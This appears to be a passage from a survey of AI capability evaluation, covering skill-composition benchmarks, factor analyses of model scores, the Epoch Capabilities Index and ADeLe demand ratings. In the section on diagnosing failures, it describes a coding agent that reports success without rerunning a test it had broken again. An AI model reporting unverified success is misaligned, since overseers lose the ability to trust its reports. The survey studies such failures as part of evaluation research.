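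As a control, the models also answered multi-step questions that needed only one skill. All eight proprietary models scored about 4 to 10 points lower on average when the skills were mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 75.0 to 70.7 percent and GPT-5.4-mini from 29.9 to 19.9. The most common error was to keep using the skill from the previous step. For instance, after a geometry problem, a small model answered a creative writing step with a short number.

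To measure how hard a particular switch is, He and colleagues define the "skill entropy" of going from one skill to another as

$$\frac{\text{average accuracy on the two skills alone} + 0.1}{\text{accuracy on the two in sequence} + 0.1}$$

If a model scores 80 and 90 percent on two skills tested separately but 70 percent on the sequence, the value is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. A value of 1 means the switch adds no difficulty. The order matters, and the hardest switch between domains was from planning to extracting information.

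The modest drops on Skill²-Bench understate how often whole tasks fail, because the score is an average over steps. If a model has an independent 70 percent chance of getting each of six steps right, it completes all six only 12 percent of the time.

He and colleagues also trained a very small model, Qwen3-4B, on 9,000 similar tasks. Its score rose from 34.4 to 68.4 percent, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 70.0 percent. Some of the improvement carried over to other benchmarks, so the model learned something general. But a model this small probably doesn't combine skills nearly as well as Opus does, and practice with the format probably explains much of the score. Combining skills at random protects a test better against memorised answers than against training on similar tasks.

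Two other tests measured how well models handle longer chains of steps. *Think Fast* (2026) found that without written reasoning, the best models could reliably follow data through five or six steps. In *VAKRA* (2026), models had to call a series of software tools, using the result of one call to choose the next. Every model except GPT-5.5 lost over 50 percent of its accuracy as the chains grew longer. Some questions also included a rule that made them unanswerable, and Claude Opus 4.7 handled only 2.4 percent of these correctly, apparently because it answered when it should have stopped. These tests predate GPT-6 Astra, so the best models may do better now.

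### Which combinations to test

Testers can draw combinations at random, as Skill-Mix does. If a system passes every task in the sample, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on its failure rate for tasks drawn the same way, however many combinations there are.

A random sample can also expose a faulty pair if the list of capabilities is short. A given pair belongs to 256 of the 1,013 combinations of ten capabilities, so about a quarter of the sample would include it. The pair is much easier to miss when the list is long. When Skill-Mix draws five of its 101 skills, a given pair appears in only 0.2 percent of the texts, so a sample of 300 would miss it 55 percent of the time.

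The larger problem is that jobs don't require random combinations of capabilities. Office work requires memory and planning together every day, but rarely requires anyone to write a red herring about sewing. A low failure rate on random combinations may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model handles the combinations that matter.

A tester can instead use a theory to choose combinations. Alazraki and colleagues paired common sense with arithmetic because earlier research had described them as dissimilar, and found a gap that tests with two similar steps had missed. With skill entropy, a tester can look for difficult switches using measurements as well as theory. Either way, the test depends on the choice of combinations and will miss a harmful interaction that nobody suspected.

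Whole tasks from real work avoid this difficulty because they contain the combinations that the work requires, in roughly the right proportions if the tasks are a fair sample. But a set of such tasks is a broad skill battery like GDPval, so the tester again has to decide which tasks to include and how to weight them. The list of capabilities is then mainly useful for explaining the results, which is hard with whole tasks because a failed task doesn't show which part failed.

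### Finding the part that failed

A long task also requires the system to do several things at once. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose five criteria for judging an AI agent's run from the first action to the last. They would test each criterion by changing one feature of the task and comparing the runs with and without the change.

| Criterion | What the agent has to do | What the tester changes |
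|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | React to details that matter and ignore others | Relevant and irrelevant details |
| Temporal continuity | Keep facts and commitments consistent | Contradictory facts, length of the session |
| Multimodal coordination | Combine different media and tools | Which media and tools are available |
| Adaptive interaction | Change its approach after feedback | Errors in the tools' output |
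| Metacognitive monitoring | Track its own progress and limits | Difficulty, including unsolvable tasks |

Upreti and colleagues' main example is a coding agent that has to fix a failing test. The agent finds that a program checks whether one number is less than another when it should also allow them to be equal, and corrects the check. The test then fails for a different reason. While dealing with that, the agent accidentally restores the original mistake, then reports success without rerunning the test. Each action might look reasonable alone, and the final score would record only a failure. Upreti and colleagues trace the failure to memory, planning and control over what the agent does next.

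That diagnosis is plausible, but reporting success without checking could equally count as poor metacognitive monitoring. Upreti and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria overlap and that one mistake can lower several scores. They haven't yet built a benchmark, so nobody knows whether two agents with the same overall score have different profiles, or whether the profiles predict different failures.

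*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct method, dividing a problem into steps and giving the model the answers one at a time until it succeeds. In the paper's example, the model has to add up the eggs that Janet uses each day, subtract them from the total, and multiply the rest by the price. It fails on the whole problem and fails again when given the result of the addition, but succeeds when also given the result of the subtraction. So it can do the multiplication alone but not the subtraction and multiplication together.

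The result rules out some possible causes but does not identify the actual one. Supplying an answer removes a step and also shortens the problem, so the model may have failed because it could not handle two steps together rather than because it had trouble with subtraction. Testing the subtraction alone would help distinguish these explanations.

Checking each step isn't always enough either, because the mistake can lie between the last step and the answer. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked whether the director of *Please Give* or of *Moonstruck* was born first. It found both birth years, correctly concluded that the director of *Moonstruck* was older, and then answered *Please Give*. In 313 of 2,598 responses from three open models, the reasoning addressed the wrong question or didn't support the answer. Every step was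 sound in 145 of those 313.

These methods work best when a task has definite steps whose answers a tester can write down in advance, as in questions about egg sales or birth years. Replying to an angry client has no such steps. If the client cancels the contract, the tester may never find out whether the system misread the complaint, forgot an earlier promise, or understood everything but used the wrong tone.

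## Whether AI abilities divide as human abilities do: the factor studies

To say which of a system's abilities failed, a tester needs a list of abilities, and most of the lists in use come from research on people. Psychologists made these lists largely by looking at which test scores rise and fall together across many people. Now that there are hundreds of language models, researchers can compare scores across models in the same way and check whether AI abilities divide as human abilities do.

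If a single factor accounts for nearly all the differences between models, five tests will rank them about as well as fifty, and most of a broad battery is redundant. If the scores divide into several factors that differ from the human ones, a test that decomposes capability into human categories may mislabel what it measures. For example, a model's "reasoning" score might depend mostly on how much text it was trained on.

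### From a table of scores to a factor

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescale every column to have an average of 0 and a variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, of 1, so each test contributes one unit of variance. They then calculate the correlation between every pair of tests, which is 1 if every model has the same rescaled score on both tests and 0 if a model's score on one does not help predict its score on the other.

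In principal component analysis, the simplest method, the researcher finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. The variance of this combination is the first eigenvalue. The second eigenvalue is the largest variance of any combination uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to the number of tests, because each test contributes one unit of variance.

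Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this for 19 models and five tests and got a first eigenvalue of 4.50. The first component therefore explains

$$\frac{4.50}{5} = 90\%$$

of the variance. It helps to know what other values would look like. If every pair of *n* tests had the same correlation *r*, the first eigenvalue would be

$$1 + (n-1)\,r$$

Five unrelated tests would have a first eigenvalue of 1, or 20 percent of the variance, which is the lowest value possible. An eigenvalue of 4.50 corresponds to a correlation of 0.875 between every pair of tests.

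Factor analysis in the strict sense separates the variance each test shares with the others from the variance unique to that test, including measurement error, and models only the shared part. The percentage of variance it explains therefore tends to be lower than in principal component analysis of the same data.

### Three factors, then one

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, including several sizes of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they named comprehension (33 percent of the variance), language modelling, or predicting the next word (31 percent), and reasoning (17 percent). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting the next word, which is hard to explain if both depend on a single ability.

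However, 29 models are very few for estimating the 351 pairwise correlations among 27 tasks. The three-factor model scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. A second analysis, though, used a method better suited to small samples and produced much the same groups. The language-modelling factor rests mainly on four tasks that directly measure word prediction. Later studies mostly leave out such tasks, so they were very unlikely to find that factor.

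Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used many more models. They took 3,862 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and cut these to 591, mainly by removing near-copies. To check directly whether the human divisions fit, they sorted 12 tests into four abilities from CHC theory: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. The divisions didn't fit. The statistical model gave two of the four abilities a negative leftover variance, and a variance cannot be negative.

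A different factor model fitted acceptably, with one general factor behind all 12 tests and a smaller one for knowledge and reading together. The general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

Individual correlations show that HellaSwag was mislabelled as a reasoning test, at least for these models. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Ilić and Gignac had classed it as fluid reasoning, along with the arithmetic test GSM8K, but the two tests correlated at only 0.58. HellaSwag correlated more strongly with a test from the reading group (0.95) and with one of miscellaneous knowledge (0.86).

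The four groups may have failed partly because of how the researchers sorted the tests. Burnell and colleagues had labelled the same HellaSwag test as domain knowledge, and Ilić and Gignac call their own reasoning tests acceptable at best. Nine of their 12 tests consist of MMLU questions, so they share a format. None of the 12 covers vision, short-term memory or speed. The failure is therefore evidence against one way of sorting a narrow set of tests, and provides little evidence about CHC theory as a whole.

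The narrow range and the length of the tests probably both make the general factor look stronger than it is. A test with hundreds of questions has little random error to weaken its correlations with other tests. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people.

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence or achievement (knowledge and skill acquired in training). Outsiders can't settle this without knowing which problems were new to a model.

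Their 65.6 percent and Krakauer's 90 percent come from different methods, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. An average correlation of 0.73 among 12 tests implies a first eigenvalue of at least 1 + 11 × 0.73, or 9.03, so principal component analysis would have given at least 75 percent. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found that a single factor explained 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and ten current benchmarks. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), one component explained 75 percent of the variance across eight tests in Danish.

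### Does the general factor shrink?

Krakauer asked whether the general factor changes over time. The data cover 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores are missing, so most of the analysis uses four or five benchmarks. On four of them (MMLU, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming), the first component explained 92 percent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. That share fell to 80 percent for models released in the next six months and to 64 percent after that, when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 arrived.

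The 64 percent figure comes from four models, which is far too few to be reliable. Krakauer shuffled the scores within each column to remove any real connection between the tests. With seven models and four tests, the shuffled data still gave a first component of 64 percent or more about one time in 20. This would happen more often with four models. Krakauer therefore only describes the last period and doesn't claim that a second factor has appeared.

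A fall from 92 to 77 percent on five benchmarks has better support, though it compares only seven models with another seven. Krakauer attributes it to companies developing their models in different directions, for example by training some specially for code. Saturation could also produce the fall, because correlations tend to shrink when all the models score near the top, and the average score rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods. Similarly, height predicts who will win at basketball well among adults in general but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall.

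Krakauer also argues that the general factor conceals trade-offs. After subtracting it from the scores of 19 models, seven of the ten correlations between the five tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction itself makes the average negative. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the general factor, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. If the remainders also have equal variance, their average correlation *r* has to satisfy

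$$5 + 20\,r = 0, \quad \text{which gives} \quad r = -0.25$$

because the variance of a sum that is always zero is zero, and that variance consists of five variances and 20 correlations (each pair counts twice). The average of −0.24 is therefore almost exactly what one would expect without any trade-off.

Within the remainders, competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were school arithmetic and programming (0.53). Models may therefore differ in hard reasoning and routine execution as well as in overall ability. But the correlation between competition mathematics and science nearly disappeared in the later group of seven models, so this division may not last.

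### Why models have so much in common

A general factor can appear across models even if none of them has anything like general intelligence. Among children aged 4 to 16, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. Release dates have a similar effect on models. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart perform differently on almost any task, which raises the correlations between tests.

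Krakauer measured this effect by fitting a straight line to each test's scores over time and keeping only how far each model was above or below the line. Release date explained between 47 and 72 percent of the variance in each test. Removing this trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90 to 77 percent, so most of the common factor remained.

Differences in scale may explain some of that remainder. Larger models trained on more text do better at most things, and two models released in the same month can differ widely in size. Ilić and Gignac found that the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) correlated at 0.54 with general ability, with most of the gain among smaller models. It may also matter that companies train on overlapping internet text and know which benchmarks their customers will look at.

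People in a psychological study are separate individuals, and the researcher can try to draw them at random from a population, but AI models have no comparable population. Many of the thousands of models on Hugging Face are adaptations of a few originals, so their scores aren't independent. Adding a hundred versions of one model to the table would change the factors, even though no model's abilities had changed. This is one reason to distrust exact percentages, whichever method produced them.

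Factor analysis also depends on differences between models, so it can't identify an ability that every model lacks. *A Definition of AGI* gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage. If every model in a study scored zero, the memory scores would have no variance and the researcher would have to drop them. The general factor could then explain 90 percent of the remaining variance even though none of the models could store long-term memories.

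This limits how far a short battery can replace a long one. Five tests may be enough to rank models, because the ranking depends on how the models differ. Finding out what none of them can do yet requires tests chosen for that purpose, no matter how strongly scores on the existing tests correlate.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index of general capability relies on models ranking similarly on different tests. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so category made little difference.

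A principal component analysis in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component and a second that was barely distinguishable from noise. The second combined strength in multi-step agentic tasks with weakness in vision and apparently in mathematics. Psychologists don't divide human abilities this way. The component is called "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, and it may reflect what Anthropic chose to train for more than any natural division of intelligence.

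The index has to compare models that took different tests. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may share no benchmark on which both get a useful score, but other models link them. If the first took tests A and B, another took B and C, and the newest took C and D, the shared tests put all three on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adapted this method from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who took different exams. The index treats a whole benchmark as one item, instead of a single question.

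According to Epoch AI, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. If *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases.

ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model has to gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 points to do so on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is near 145.4. At a capability of 174, the formula predicts over 99 percent on ARC-AGI and about 91 percent on WeirdML, so only WeirdML could still separate the strongest models.

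Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, because each depends on the others. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 percent to qualify. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced the current version, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best guess. The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch sets it by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

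Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026. Small differences between scores mean little. For example, Epoch AI's table of earlier records gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, but each score is uncertain by about three points either way.

The index is most useful over long periods, because single benchmarks saturate within a few years. Epoch AI used it to show that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models.

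A single overall score can also hide differences between skills. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Lee's breakdown in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. A programmer who chose by the overall index would have picked the model that scored lower in software engineering. Epoch AI points out that specialised models can get low scores despite being very capable in their field, and that developers can raise a score by optimising for particular benchmarks.

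The index doesn't show how close a model is to human ability either, and adding people to it would probably be hard. All slopes in its formula are positive, so a test-taker with a higher capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark. But the crowd workers who took MMLU did worse than GPT-3, and they could surely work out (1 + 1) × 2, which GPT-3 could not. No single position for them on the scale fits both results. One dimension may therefore be enough to compare models with one another but not with people.

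### Do human tests mean the same thing for a machine?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. They compare using human tests to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot was dead.

Their argument is that a psychological test consists of more than its questions. Its designers try the questions on a sample of some population, such as English-speaking adults, and estimate how strongly each answer depends on the trait they want to measure. In simplified notation,

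$$X = a + \lambda T + \varepsilon$$

where *X* is the score on a question, *T* the person's level of the trait, *a* a baseline, λ the loading (how much the score rises with the trait) and ε random error. A test is measurement invariant between two groups if members with the same *T* have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. Without this, equal scores need not mean equal levels of the trait.

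When people repeat a list of words from memory, λ is large. Models that copy the list from the prompt might all get full marks, which would make *a* high and λ close to zero. The score would then contain almost no information about differences in the models' memory. To check for this, researchers can estimate the loadings separately for people and models and compare them.

A model's average score on a questionnaire can match human averages even if its answers don't depend on the questions. Human averages on one personality questionnaire lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Such questionnaires reverse the scoring of some questions, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" and agreeing with "I am quiet" move the score in opposite directions. If half of the questions are reversed, a model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on half of them and 2 on the rest. Its average is 3, which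 is within the human range.

*M3GIA* (2024), a benchmark for AI models that handle text and images, follows the practice that Sühr and colleagues object to. It has 18 types of question based on CHC theory. The paper fitted a model of general intelligence to the scores of 80 people in each language. That may be a sound way to weight the questions for people, but it can't show that the same weights suit AI models.

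Sühr and colleagues also think that researchers use circular reasoning to justify new intelligence benchmarks. A team may cite the correlation between its benchmark's scores and those on older benchmarks, but if the older ones measure something other than intelligence, the correlation suggests that the new one does too. The shared quantity might just be the amount of computing used in training. They think that researchers could call it intelligence only if it were related to the things that intelligence is related to in people.

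*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the single factor as a reason to use more human tests. If ordinary benchmarks all measure much the same thing, tests that neuropsychologists designed to isolate basic abilities could reveal differences that the benchmarks miss. Ilić and Gignac likewise hope for benchmarks of memory span and processing speed. This is a good reason to try human tests, but researchers still need to check whether the tests isolate the same abilities in a model.

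In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argues that reusing published human tests for AI is a poor idea, because developers can build the solutions into a program, but that psychologists' methods for designing and checking tests are worth borrowing.

Another reply is that if AGI means a machine that can do what people can do, human tasks are relevant however the machine's abilities divide. Testers don't need to compare loadings to show that a system without long-term memory lacks something people have. Invariance becomes essential when they label a result "working memory", for example, and use it to predict other behaviour.

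Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models and tracking progress. They doubt that a comparison between a model and people on one task holds on another, since even rankings of models are stable only if the models had the same training data. The case against human tests is therefore strongest for their most ambitious use, which is to measure underlying capabilities that predict performance at work.

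No study has yet settled whether AI abilities divide as human ones do. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project that rates the demands of tasks, attributes the conflict between findings of three factors and of one partly to the tests, which must cover most aspects of intelligence before factor analysis can reveal its structure. Psychologists needed decades to assemble such a set of tests. A fair trial for AI would need several unsaturated tests of each proposed ability, including memory and perception, and many models of about the same age that aren't copies of one another. There may not be enough such models. *AI Cartography* (2026) proposes getting more information from existing models by analysing their results on individual questions. One of its statistical models separates a general factor from factors specific to each benchmark, which shows how much a benchmark adds beyond general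 ability.

Experiments can get around the shortage of models. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can change an AI system in ways that psychologists can't change a person, for example by controlling its training data. A laboratory could train several copies of one model, give one extra practice in arithmetic and another extra practice in reading, and see which other scores rise. If practice in arithmetic also improved planning but left reading unchanged, that would be better evidence of an ability shared by arithmetic and planning than a correlation among models that differ in age, size and maker.

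## Rating what each task demands: ADeLe and the OECD indicators

Factor studies infer capabilities from the scores of many models, so their results can change when researchers add or drop models. A tester can also rate how much logic, arithmetic or specialist knowledge each question in a broad battery demands. A single model's successes and failures then show what level of demand it can meet in each capability. AI GameStore rated its games in a similar way.

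Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, rated the demands of 16,108 questions and tested 15 language models on them. The article appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, a year after the preprint. Zhou and colleagues call the rated battery ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. They object to benchmark averages because a score means little without the difficulty of the questions, just as a high jumper's success rate means little without the height of the bar. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solves 79.8 percent of the problems from an American mathematics competition, but any one problem may be easy or very hard.

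### From the OECD's abilities to 18 scales

ADeLe's scales derive from a list of abilities that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, presented in its project on AI and the future of skills. The project's AI capability indicators are meant to help people compare what AI can do with what jobs require. The OECD's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* recommends comparing the two by ability, because success at one task is a poor guide to success at others. For example, computers beat the best chess players in the late 1990s but took about 20 more years to reach human level at Go, using a completely different approach.

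Lists of human abilities and job skills didn't suit this purpose. Two abilities can look like one in people simply because people who have the first usually have the second, and a machine may have only one of them. Hernández-Orallo and Vold therefore merged lists from human psychology, research on animal cognition and AI, including the competency areas of the 2009 roadmap. They kept two abilities separate if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. The result was 14 abilities:

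- memory, attention, planning, and learning and abstraction
- visual processing, auditory processing, physical interaction and navigation
- language, communication, emotion and self-control, and understanding other minds
- quantitative and logical reasoning, and metacognition

Other researchers wrote a rubric for each ability and used it to mark which abilities were necessary for tasks from worker surveys, occupational databases and AI benchmarks. This let them compare jobs and AI tests in the same terms. But the marks were only yes or no, so adding up a restaurant bill and auditing a bank would get the same mark for quantitative reasoning.

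Zhou and colleagues, who include Hernández-Orallo, replaced the yes-or-no ratings with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high). They adapted seven of the abilities, split some of them, and added scales for knowledge and other sources of difficulty.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Capabilities (11) | Attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, three kinds of metacognition, understanding other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
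| Knowledge (5) | Everyday life, formal sciences, natural sciences, applied sciences, social sciences and humanities |
| Other difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unusual the question is), volume (how long it takes) |

The last two scales, atypicality and volume, help to avoid misreading a result. Low atypicality is a warning of contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the question in training. High volume can make a question harder without requiring more ability. For example, a question that contains ten easy sums is hard to get entirely right, but it needs no more mathematical ability than one easy sum. A separate number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess fails, which is 75 percent for a question with four options.

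Each level is supposed to mean the same on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) should be able to answer a question at level *l*, which is one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. Zhou and colleagues haven't checked this on people, and one of their examples doesn't fit. They suggest that the Sally–Anne test, which resembles the 2009 roadmap's task about Sam and the moved ball, may be level 4 for understanding other minds, but most schoolchildren can pass it. The scales are therefore safer for comparing two questions about other minds than for comparing one of those questions with a question about physics.

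### How a rating becomes an ability score

GPT-4o rated the questions on 18 scales. For each scale, it received a rubric that describes the levels and gives three sample questions for each level. It reasoned in writing and then chose a level. This produced 289,944 ratings of questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

Five members of the team checked 50 questions per scale. Three of them rated each question, and they discussed large disagreements until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. Before the discussion, the human raters' agreement with one another averaged 0.83.

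To measure a capability, the researchers sort the questions by their level on that scale and plot the share that a model answers correctly at each level. Since a question may be difficult for some other reason, they keep only the questions that have no higher rating on any other scale. For knowledge of the natural sciences, this leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 questions. They then fit the type of curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, which falls as demand rises. In simplified notation, the chance of success at demand *d* is

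$$\frac{1}{1+e^{k(d-a)}}$$

where *a* is the level at which the model succeeds half the time and *k* is the steepness of the curve. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an *a* of 4.3 for the natural sciences. It does much better than 50 percent on level 2 questions and worse than 50 percent on level 5 questions.

The demands come from rubrics, whereas the difficulties in Epoch's index come from models' results, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. The score also depends much less than an average does on how many hard questions the battery contains. Llama got 62 percent of the natural science questions right. If the battery contained 500 copies of each level 5 question, that average would fall below 40 percent, but *a* would still be 4.3.

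The published ability score is the area under the curve, which equals

$$\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(1+e^{ka}\right)$$

For a steep curve, this area is almost the same as *a*. With *a* = 4.3 and *k* = 1, it is 4.31. With *k* = 0.3 it is 5.11, so a model with a flat curve gets a score higher than its halfway point. The curves for the social sciences were among the flattest, so those scores need more caution. Scores above 5 are also uncertain because they depend on extending the curve beyond the highest level in the battery. The fit assumes that success falls to zero at level 20 and gives this assumption half the total weight.

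### One task and two systems

Suppose an office AI system has to write to a client who is angry about a wrong invoice. The task requires level 2 in quantitative reasoning, level 4 in understanding other minds and level 3 in verbal expression. System A scores 5, 3 and 4 on these scales, and system B scores 3, 5 and 4, so both average 4.

In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues give a simple formula for predicting success. It uses the curve above, with *k* = 1, to calculate a chance of success for each scale, then combines these chances with a generalized mean. The table uses the geometric mean and leaves out the other 15 scales and unguessability.

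| Scale | Demand | Ability of A | Chance for A | Ability of B | Chance for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 5 | 95% | 3 | 73% |
| Understanding other minds | 4 | 3 | 27% | 5 | 73% |
| Verbal expression | 3 | 4 | 73% | 4 | 73% |
| **Combined** | | | **57%** | | **73%** |

The table shows why System B is the better choice. If the client weren't angry and the demand for understanding other minds fell to 1, System A would be slightly ahead, with 85 percent to B's 81.

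Under this formula, A's skill with numbers partly makes up for its poor understanding of people. If the weakest capability decided the result, A's chance would be only 27 percent. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of the mean, and one slightly more lenient than the geometric mean best distinguished the questions a model would get right from those it would get wrong. With the geometric mean, the predicted chances were off by about 21 percentage points on average, so the 57 and 73 percent are rough estimates.

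### Predicting success on new tasks

To improve predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, for each of the 15 models. Each forest uses a question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. They compared this method with two predictors that use the question's text. One is a random forest given the average of the words' numerical codes, and the other is a small Llama model trained to make the same predictions.

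Each predictor is scored by how often it gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The supplement adds another comparison, in which GPT-4o simply rates each question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

| Predictor | New questions, familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 |
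| Word codes | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Single difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 |

A benchmark average would score 0.5 because it gives every question the same chance of being answered correctly. The demand levels also take little compute to use once GPT-4o has rated the questions. Training the random forest took about four seconds per model, while training the Llama predictor took around 300 hours on a graphics processor.

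The hardest test was to predict results on entire benchmarks that the predictor hadn't seen in training. The demand levels scored 0.75 and the single difficulty rating scored 0.70, while the two text-based predictors dropped much further than they had on new tasks. The 18 scales therefore help a lot on familiar kinds of task but much less on unfamiliar kinds, which matter most to someone who wants to use AI for new work. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to gaps in the battery, which contains few very hard questions and doesn't cover many combinations of demands.

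Other researchers have started to use the ratings. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses them to estimate, before a model answers, how likely it is to fail.

### What the benchmarks demand

Testers can use the ratings to check whether a benchmark measures what its makers say, before any model takes it. Zhou and colleagues did this for the 20 benchmarks. A benchmark passed if the capabilities it was supposed to measure had an average demand of at least 2 and a good spread of levels, and all other demands averaged below 2. None passed. For example, MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but only attention had both a high enough average and a wide enough spread, because the model has to find the right figures in a long patient record. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, and different ones would change some of the verdicts.

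The ratings can also explain results that seem to conflict. One of DeepSeek's smaller models scored 90.5 percent on the school arithmetic test GSM8K but 13.3 percent on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, though both are meant to test mathematical reasoning. Its ability scores for quantitative reasoning, logic and abstraction were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, while a typical hard OlymMATH problem has demands of around 4 and sometimes 5. Whether the model can reason therefore depends on how difficult the reasoning is.

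The profiles of the 15 models differed in ways that a single score would hide. Larger models did better mainly on knowledge. Models that reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, did better on logic, mathematics and understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested the last of these.

### Matching profiles to jobs

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues used ratings of this kind to compare AI systems with office and other work. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks and averaged the two ratings. The two models' ratings barely agreed on two of the 18 capabilities, so the researchers dropped them, although an office system needs both. These were attention and inhibitory control, and prospective memory (remembering to do something later). Many of the remaining 16 capabilities had such similar patterns of demand that the researchers merged them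 into eight.

They estimated all eight capabilities together, using a statistical model in which a weak capability lowers the chance of success more than a comparably strong one raises it. To test the method, they invented 20 agents with known profiles and simulated their answers. The estimates matched the true profiles well, with an average correlation of 0.84. But the invented agents followed the same rules as the statistical model, so the result doesn't show that real AI systems follow those rules.

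For the jobs, each employee chose the five most important activities in their work. They then designed a "robot helper" for each activity by dividing 100 points among the five capabilities the helper would need most. A system's suitability for an activity is the geometric mean of the system's capability levels, weighted by these points.

The six systems, all from Google and OpenAI, were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding. They were weakest at planning actions, reasoning about how to use things, and keeping track of objects out of sight. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 activities, and the order of the others changed little. This is because employees gave most of their points to much the same capabilities for every activity, including planning, factual knowledge and language. The matching was hardly more useful than an overall score for choosing between these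 systems, but it was more useful for choosing which activities to try them on. Research, administration and data analysis ranked highest when the researchers also took into account how important each activity was.

The differences between capabilities are less certain than they look. The systems correctly answered 59 percent of the questions that needed factual knowledge and 57 percent of those that needed reasoning about how to use things, and nearly every question needed both. Yet their estimated capability levels were 5.6 for factual knowledge and 1.2 for reasoning about use, on a scale where demands range from 0 to 5. This gap comes from the demand ratings and the statistical model. Prunty and colleagues also don't assume that level 4 is equally hard for every capability, so some of the differences may come from how they wrote the rubrics.

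Most of the questions were text, which leaves out much of the visual work, long-term planning and use of software that a job involves. The researchers also tested the models without tools, though in practice a program that tracks open files could make up for a model's tendency to lose track of things. The employees' answers have limits too. Employees rarely chose metacognition or spatial reasoning, perhaps because people use these abilities without noticing.

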